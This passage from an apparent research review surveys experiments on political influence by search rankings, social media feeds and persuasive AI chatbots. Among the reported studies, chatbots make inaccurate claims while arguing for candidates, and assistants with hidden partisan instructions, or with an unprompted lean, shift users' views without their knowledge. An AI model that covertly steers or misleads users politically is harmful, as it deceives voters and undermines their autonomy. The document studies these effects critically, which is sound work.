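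Dyslexa also could not hold a conversation. A modern assistant can respond to doubts and adapt its argument, which could make it more persuasive, but a user can also ask it for the other side's case. Experiments in which chatbots argue with people test the effect of conversation more directly. The 2022 results show that a short answer can change a stated vote without any back-and-forth, at least among people who know nothing about the choice.

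Noticing bias seemed to protect some of Dyslexa's listeners. Among people who heard four one-sided answers, the VMP was 21.7% for those who reported bias and 75.0% for those who did not. After six answers, the figures were almost the same (63.3% and 67.4%), so it is unclear how well noticing bias protects users.

### From one sitting to an election

Epstein's institute produced most of these experiments, using much the same method each time. He and his co-authors reply that others have replicated the effect. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all* (Epstein and Li, 2024), which found similar shifts on topics outside politics, cites 15 papers as full or partial replications. The repeat with British candidates had three co-authors from Northeastern University, including Robertson, who had moved there by then. Independent experiments on vaccination by Allam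 and colleagues in 2014 also found that the order of search results can affect beliefs. Together, these studies give good reason to think the order matters, but little evidence of how much it would change votes in a real election.

Each search experiment also covered a single session, and participants gave their opinions again within minutes. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect might be short-lived, but argue that a company would show people biased results for weeks or months. Epstein has since tested repeated exposure, and *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports larger shifts when people see several pieces of content with the same bias. That would make a long campaign of biased results more effective than a single search. But the size of the shift after several exposures doesn't show how much of it would remain on election day.

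Using unfamiliar candidates was deliberate, because undecided voters often settle close elections and it is hard to recruit enough of them during a real one. But someone who cannot choose between two familiar candidates differs from someone who has never heard of either. Of the five experiments from 2015, only the Indian one tested people who knew the candidates and were hearing from rival campaigns, and it found a much smaller shift.

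Epstein and Robertson argue that rival campaigns can't counteract a biased search ranking, and compare it to having Fox News as the country's only television network. Campaigns can't change the ranking, but they can still reach the same voters through advertising, news coverage and volunteers. Epstein and Robertson also cite DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate that Fox News's arrival in American towns shifted between 0.4% and 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates. That estimate concerns actual votes, whereas none of the search experiments recorded how anyone later voted.

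In 2017, Epstein and his co-authors wrote that their results should be read as an "upper-bound" on the influence of ranking on undecided voters who search online. They had chosen the most one-sided pages they could find, and participants could not type their own searches. The 2022 paper is less cautious, estimating that biased answers could shift 2.9 million votes in an American presidential election if 10% of voters were undecided and relied on them. It suggests that the real situation is probably worse.

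### Whether Google favours a candidate

The experiments show what a search engine might be able to do, but they contain no evidence about what Google does. In *America's Digital Shield*, an earlier version of his testimony, Epstein (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024 if nobody monitored it.

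Epstein's evidence comes from people who let his team record what they see online. The Los Angeles Times article *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019) describes one such project, which tracked 47,300 searches by dozens of undecided voters in three California districts that Democrats won in 2018. Mainstream outlets such as The New York Times dominated Google's results, while Yahoo and Bing more often showed conservative sites such as Breitbart. Using a model based on his research, Epstein estimated that Google's results had persuaded 35,455 voters to choose a Democrat.

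That total depends on several assumptions, including that a mainstream news site favours Democrats in the way that the pages in Epstein's experiments favoured a candidate, and that the people who saw these results reacted as strongly as participants in the experiments. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor of information studies, questioned how many undecided voters use Google to decide. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that the company had investigated Epstein's findings and found his methods flawed. The company says it ranks news by how timely, relevant and authoritative it is.

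The two sides also disagree about what a neutral ranking would look like. Epstein told the newspaper that Breitbart should rank higher because of its large readership, and that its absence might indicate a blacklist. Safiya Noble, who studies bias in search engines, objected to the idea that Google should balance professional newsrooms with propaganda outlets. Ranking sites by traffic could produce a different political lean from ranking them by reliability, even if nobody intended to help a candidate.

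Other researchers have audited real search results and not found the pattern Epstein describes. Robertson, his co-author on the first experiments, led one of these audits, *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018). After Donald Trump's inauguration, 187 people installed a browser extension that collected results pages from their own computers. The researchers scored each website by the politics of the people who shared it on Twitter. They found little evidence that Google matched results to each user's politics. Google's ordering moved the average lean of a page to the right, compared with weighting every result equally.

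Metaxa and colleagues at Stanford examined the first page of Google results for candidates in the 2018 congressional elections. They left out campaign sites, social media and encyclopedias, and scored the news sources using the sharing habits of about 44,000 liberal and conservative Twitter users (Stanford News, 2019). They found no overall political bias.

Both audits judged websites by their audiences, which can miss bias in individual articles. A newspaper with mostly liberal readers may publish a favourable story about a Republican, and an outlet with a balanced audience may publish an attack on a candidate. In the experiments, people rated how much each page favoured a candidate, which avoids this problem but is slow for the thousands of pages in an audit.

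Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, used a list of partisan words to compare the short extracts that Google displays under its links with the full web pages. The extracts were generally more partisan than the pages, whether the search itself leaned left or right. If such extracts influence voters, they could push people on each side in different directions, so some of the effect on the vote margin would cancel out.

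## Social media feeds changed by experiment, 2020 to 2026

Unlike a search engine, a social media feed chooses posts for people who may not have asked a question, and most of the posts have nothing to do with politics. Since 2020, researchers have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of people for days, weeks or months. Most were using their own accounts, often during a real campaign, so the results are a better guide to ordinary life than those from a mock search engine. The changes often had a large effect on which posts people saw but a much smaller effect on their opinions.

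### How a feed chooses posts

The simplest feed is chronological and shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. An algorithmic feed, or recommendation system, collects posts the user might see and predicts how likely the user is to click on, like or comment on each one. It then combines these predictions into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

Suppose a like counts for 1 and a comment for 10. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a comment scores 0.25. An angry post about taxes with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment scores 0.35, so it appears above the photo without anyone having to decide to promote politics. Established platforms, however, use many signals and typically don't aim simply to maximise short-run engagement, according to testimony published by MIT (2021).

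An algorithmic feed can also show posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which examined Twitter feeds from February 2023, notes that the engagement-based feed included such posts, while the chronological feed showed only what followed accounts posted or retweeted.

A new feed ranking immediately changes which posts people see, but their opinions change only if they notice the posts, believe them and don't hear something more convincing elsewhere. Politics is also a small part of most feeds. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020, and news 6.7%.

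### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who agreed to take part. Meta paid the costs and its employees co-wrote the papers. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis, which they registered in advance, and Meta could not block publication.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones from 24 September to 23 December 2020. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change.

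Guess and colleagues also tested feeds with fewer reshared posts. They found that reshares spread political news but have no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions. Tech Policy Press covers the paper in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the idea that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. For the same three months, they lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. The experiment included 23,377 users. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%, or from 143 a day to 92. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from sources with no clear lean made up the rest of the difference. People also became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

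None of the eight main measures of opinion changed significantly. Seven estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SDs) of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight. The least certain estimate was for the measure closest to voting, how well people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. That match rose by 0.056 SD, the opposite of what the idea predicts, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.11.

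This is good evidence against a large effect, but the researchers had planned for a sample that could detect a change in vote choice of about 1.6 percentage points, so a smaller shift could have gone unnoticed. The experiment was also a poor test of how much a platform could help one candidate. It moved liberal posts down in liberals' feeds and conservative posts down in conservatives' feeds, so any shifts in votes would have partly cancelled out.

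Another Meta experiment removed political ads. According to a research brief published by the Cato Institute, the ads had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes. The upper limit in the brief is 30 net votes for each extra $1,000 a party spent, which could still make the ads good value for a campaign.

### Paying people to leave

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested the largest change to a feed, which is removing it. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. During the five weeks when only the first group was being paid to stay off, the offer reduced daily use by about 83%.

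People who left Facebook knew less about recent news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a deactivation study during the 2022 French presidential election, found the same. Turnout did not change on either platform, and the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than about 1.6 points. Polarization, trust in the election and views of the candidates barely changed.

Leaving Facebook may have shifted votes away from Trump. Allcott and colleagues scored each person +1 for a Trump vote, −1 for a Biden vote and 0 for anything else, so the average score is Trump's margin among the participants. Leaving Facebook lowered this margin by 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 4.6), but the result fell just short of the researchers' threshold for significance after they corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Leaving Instagram had no significant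 effect on votes.

The paper equates the Facebook estimate with 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Biden. But the estimate is an average over everyone in the sample, so 1.3% of all participants would have to switch, roughly twice as many people. Gentzkow told Nieman Lab that the estimate was what would happen if 1% of voters switched from Trump to Biden, which fits the numbers better.

A shift of that size could decide a close state, but there are reasons to doubt the estimate. Participants reported their own votes, and their opinion of Trump fell by only 0.013 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues calculate that such a fall would lower the margin by about 0.8 points, not 2.6. They base this on how closely opinions of Trump matched votes for him in the control group. The participants were also unusual, since few of the 10.6 million people Meta invited took part.

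People who deactivated their accounts lost their friends' posts, their groups and the campaigns' ads along with Facebook's ranking, so even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the ranking favoured Trump. Allcott and colleagues suggest that Trump's campaign may have used Facebook more effectively, or that the posts people saw may have favoured him overall.

### Meta's emergency measures

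Around the time of the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes, which Meta called "break-glass" measures, came in the middle of the chronological-feed experiment and changed the control group's feed. Guess and colleagues did not report them.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate set of Facebook data to measure how often people viewed news from more than a thousand outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain much of that difference, and that readers could wrongly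 conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

The measures probably do not explain the whole difference between the two feeds. They were in place for only part of the experiment, but even if they had reduced untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout, that feed would still have had about 22% less of it than the chronological feed without them. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

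Science, which had published the original paper, ran the criticism with a reply and an editorial, Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. The original team replied that their results applied only to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, that they had said in the paper that a different ranking might give different results, and that their overall conclusions stood. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Meta had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

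The dispute is mainly about what people saw. It also means that the null result for opinions comes from comparing a chronological feed with an unusually clean algorithmic one. The deactivation experiment is largely unaffected, because it ended as the measures began. The dispute shows that when researchers study a company's product, including an AI assistant, the company can change what the control group gets during the study.

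### X's algorithm switched on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks that summer. The experiment moved about half of the 1,206 users who had been on the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and about half of the other 3,759 from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one.

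The differences below are in percentage points, and compare people who switched feeds with people who stayed on the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | 95% confidence interval | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
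| Has an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the last column was significant. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had no measurable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

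The researchers recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants to see what the algorithm was promoting. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts was only slightly higher in the algorithmic feed, at 33.0% compared with 32.0%. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, so a measurable change in opinion accompanied only a modest change in the balance between them.

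Gauthier and colleagues think the effect went only one way because of whom people chose to follow. People who tried the algorithm began following conservative activists, whom they would then see in a chronological feed too. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who had used the algorithm for years would already follow such accounts, so turning it off would change little.

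The experiment does not prove this explanation, though it is plausible. Users had chosen their original feed, and those on the chronological one were older, better educated and more interested in news. The effects stayed about the same after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. The separate results in the table are also imprecise, with intervals from about 1 point to about 10.

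The algorithm's lean to the right may predate Elon Musk's ownership of the company. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study done at Twitter (Huszár and colleagues, 2022), which found that the platform's algorithm already favored right-wing content after its introduction in 2016. The study measured which politicians' posts the algorithm amplified, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

### Feeds reranked from outside

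Experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation. Tucker and Allen (2025) say in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that companies rarely give it. Researchers can instead use a browser extension that intercepts the posts a platform sends to a user's computer and reorders them before they appear on the screen.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to change the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them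 feel colder.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five new rankings, which included promoting constructive posts, adding reliable news and showing posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap in feelings by 1.5 points, roughly the amount it has grown every two and a half years in the United States over the long term. They had no effect on support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

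That result was barely statistically significant, and the extension could not change what people saw on their phones. The participants were mostly Democrats, and many people who installed the extension left the study too early to be counted. Still, all five estimates pointed in the same direction, and their average was similar in size to Piccardi's, although Piccardi's figure covers only feelings towards the other party.

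A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University built whole feeds for Bluesky, a smaller network that lets anyone write a ranking algorithm. According to Northwestern University (2026), 2,000 Republicans and Democrats used one of three feeds for two months around the 2024 election. The feed that maximised engagement showed more toxic political posts than the chronological one. The third feed, which gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts, exposed people to less contentious content without making the platform less enjoyable.

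Liu and colleagues (2025) used an imitation of YouTube to test the fear that its recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme videos. They found that a short period of one-sided recommendations had only limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues warn that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones. A short session also cannot show the effects of years of watching.

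### Why only some changes moved opinion

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from the thresholds researchers use for significance. Leaving Facebook reduced hostility between the parties by an estimated 0.031 SD, which Allcott and colleagues reported as not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Stray and colleagues reported a significant effect for the new rankings they tested, though the estimated reduction was slightly smaller, at 0.027 SD.

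Effects this small are hard to detect. A reviewer of the Bluesky study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, warned that the planned sample of about 530 people per feed was probably too small to show a change in hostility. With groups of that size, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.12 standard deviations (SD). An experiment would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD, though surveying the same people several times reduces that number.

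This can't explain the 0.12 SD shift on X, because the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources was precise enough to have detected a shift that large. One difference is that X's algorithm added political content to people's feeds, while most of the Meta experiments took something away. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded posts, and they noted that increasing them might have a larger effect.

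Whether an experiment made posts more or less prominent doesn't fully explain the results, since Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings by making some posts less prominent. They moved down only hostile posts, whereas Nyhan and colleagues moved down everything from like-minded sources, including family photos. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, or by about one post a day.

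Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views of current events, such as the war in Ukraine, but not in party loyalty. People form party loyalty over many years, and it predicts how they will vote better than their views of current events do. None of the feed experiments on X measured votes, so they don't show how many votes a shift of 0.12 SD on issues would change.

Longer experiments do not necessarily have larger effects. Showing people less hostile posts for ten days changed how they felt, but showing them fewer like-minded posts for three months did not. A longer study gives people time to follow new accounts, but no experiment has randomly assigned people's feeds for several years. Nyhan and colleagues say their experiment could not measure the effect of all the time people had already spent on Facebook.

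Timing may also matter. In an earlier experiment, leaving Facebook before the 2018 midterms reduced disagreement on political issues by 0.10 SD, whereas Allcott and colleagues ruled out an effect as large as 0.04 SD in 2020. They suggest that people hear so much about politics elsewhere during a presidential election that losing one source makes little difference. The effect on engagement may vary over time too. Using a simulation based on retweets, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed reduced engagement in most months but increased it in about a third.

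### When everyone's feed changes

All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of a platform's users. The participants' friends kept sharing the same posts, and politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, all of these people might change what they post.

Stray and colleagues expect this to make the effect larger. People who feel less hostile share fewer hostile posts, so their friends see fewer of them, and writers who depend on the ranking learn to produce what it rewards. Facebook's 2012 voting reminder affected users' friends, which suggests that influence can spread this way. But a change that helped one candidate could also lead the other side to complain, advertise more or move to another platform. An experiment on individual users doesn't show which of these responses would be stronger.

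Companies make such changes themselves. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked 40 news organisations and found that reactions to their Facebook posts fell by 78% in those years, while reactions to other kinds of pages rose. The news organisations had not posted less, and interest in news had not declined. The change was far larger than those in most experiments, but it affected everyone at once, so there was no control group for testing whether it changed anyone's opinions.

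The apparent size of a platform-wide change can depend on how it is measured. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found an immediate and lasting change in the share of political posts in people's feeds, although the number of political posts barely changed.

The same limit applies to experiments on AI assistants, because a test on a few thousand users would miss some effects of a company giving every user a version with a political lean. People would also hear the assistant's arguments from friends and colleagues who used it, which could increase its influence, but journalists and rival campaigns would be more likely to notice and respond, which could reduce it.

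## Conversations with an AI that argues or leans

Tens of thousands of people have discussed politics with chatbots in survey experiments, and researchers usually instructed the chatbot to change the person's mind. Fewer experiments used chatbots that only had a political lean, which is closer to what people might encounter in an everyday assistant.

### Chatbots that campaigned for a candidate

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots during three national campaigns. The American experiment ran in late August and early September 2024, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The 2,306 participants rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for one of them, then rated both again. Vargiu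 and Nai's commentary in Nature, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), describes three rounds of messages and a chatbot instructed to stay respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to each person. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots discussing Harris's policies moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The chatbots arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points, though Polskie Radio quotes Czarnek as saying 2.3. News coverage often says the chatbots were four times as persuasive as video ads from earlier elections. That comparison fits the 3.9-point effect, but a 1.51-point effect would be only about one and a half times as large as the ads'.

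The effects were larger abroad. Waldron reports that among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved the attitudes and voting intentions of people who opposed the chatbot's candidate by about 10 points. In the Star's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, a senior author, says roughly one in 10 respondents in the two countries switched when asked how they would vote that day. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

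The Massachusetts result fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that persuasion works better without party labels. But a lack of party labels cannot explain the results in Canada and Poland, where the candidates belonged to well-known parties. Americans may have heard more about Trump than Canadians or Poles had about their candidates, but the experiments did not test this.

Vargiu and Nai put the initial American effect at 2 to 3 points on the rating scale, and about a third of it, a point or less, remained a month later. The researchers had also told the chatbots to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage opponents from voting. The chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at mobilizing supporters, and explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive tactics.

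Factual arguments worked best, and chatbots that could not use facts were much less persuasive. But in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though both were told to be truthful. A company could therefore give both sides the same tool and still mislead one side's audience more often.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

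Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared 19 language models on 707 British political issues. They collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom, who rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The models' average effect was 9.4 points.

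By varying one feature at a time, the researchers could estimate how much each contributed.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
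| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference in the first row most likely comes from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. OpenAI had not announced that the newer version was more persuasive. An update meant to improve an assistant in general could therefore unintentionally make it noticeably more persuasive.

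The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot too, though it would lack a large company's audience.

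Tailoring arguments to sway a particular person, a use of AI that many people worry about, never added more than one point in these experiments, even when the models had the person's age, party, ideology and reasons for their opinion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short text.

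The number of factual claims explained much of the variation in persuasion. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the models to use facts worked better than seven other approaches, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, but it also made them less accurate. With that instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

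Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The errors themselves do not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors more likely arise because a model asked for more and more evidence runs out of good evidence. Even if chatbots were required to be accurate, they could still persuade people with a long, one-sided list of true claims.

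### AI against expert persuaders

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, with people who had strong reasons to do well. British participants each discussed one of 10 policies in a typed conversation, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

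The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

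| Persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first two studies covered every group except the canvassers, and none of the 275 people in them had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. The amount the AI wrote seems to explain most of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

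This is better evidence than the correlations from 2025, because the researchers assigned the limit at random. But the limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. People were also poor at spotting errors, since whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what they heard was false.

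The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points in this setting, yet campaign contact barely changed general-election votes in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments. The results differ partly because a policy is easier to argue about than a familiar candidate, and partly because paid participants stay for the whole conversation, whereas voters can close the door. Both factors would also shrink the AI's effect in a real election, so its lead over the canvassers is better evidence of its skill in argument than of how many votes it would change.

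Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. An assistant that people consult every week could keep renewing the effect, but these experiments did not test repeated conversations on the same issue.

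### Petitions and donations

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could get people to do something that takes more effort than changing an opinion on a survey. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models argue for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

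The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Effects on donations were smaller. In the first study, participants gave the organisation an average of eight pence more from a bonus payment, or 4.9% of the bonus.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared an AI with professional canvassers at raising donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and let participants give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type, which may not be how they persuade best. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than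 the control group.

In the petition experiments, telling the model to provide information about the issue was one of the best ways to increase support for a petition but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the cause, which is persuasion, while behaviour changed most among existing supporters, which resembles mobilization.

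Hackenburg and colleagues go further, reporting that effects on opinion and behaviour were uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few points, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.55 and 0.8. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which would hide any relationship. The reversal in the information strategy's ranking is stronger evidence that changing opinions and changing behaviour work differently.

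The 19.7 points are a poor estimate of the likely effect on turnout. Signing took about a minute on a device people were already using, straight after the conversation, whereas voting can mean registering weeks ahead and travelling to a polling place. Facebook's reminder raised turnout by less than half a point. A chatbot might do better, since it can help someone plan when and how to vote, but neither set of experiments measured voting.

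### Assistants that lean without being told to persuade

A company could try to help a candidate by giving its assistant a political point of view and letting people ask their own questions, without telling the assistant to persuade them. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of assistant in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, using GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. They added hidden text before each message to give the model liberal or conservative positions, and kept a control version neutral. The 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, did not know that their chatbot might be biased.

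In one task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most used it like a search engine and began by asking what the subject was. Conservative versions of the chatbot made Democrats more favourable to conservative causes, and liberal versions made Republicans less favourable to them. On liberal causes, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, which also moved people to the left.

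In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services, and the chatbot commented on their plan. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The biased versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as safety or fairness.

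These opinions were easy to change. Most people had no settled view of the Lacey Act of 1900, one of the topics, just as the Americans who heard answers about Australian candidates had no settled view of those candidates. The budget was for an imaginary city, so it could not affect anyone, and nearly half of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on it.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) used better-known choices and models that nobody had made partisan. Before Joe Biden left the 2024 race, 695 registered voters discussed Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. Another 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead. The researchers told the models to discuss the candidates' policies but not to persuade anyone. All three models favoured Biden, even when talking to Trump supporters.

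In the headline result, Biden's lead among people who talked to a model grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. To calculate this, Potter and colleagues asked people to divide 100 points between the candidates and counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 as a Biden voter. Someone who moved from 50 to 51 therefore counted as a new Biden voter, and 24.3% of those who started at 50 moved towards Biden. The 4.6% also compares the same people before and after, without subtracting any change in the control group.

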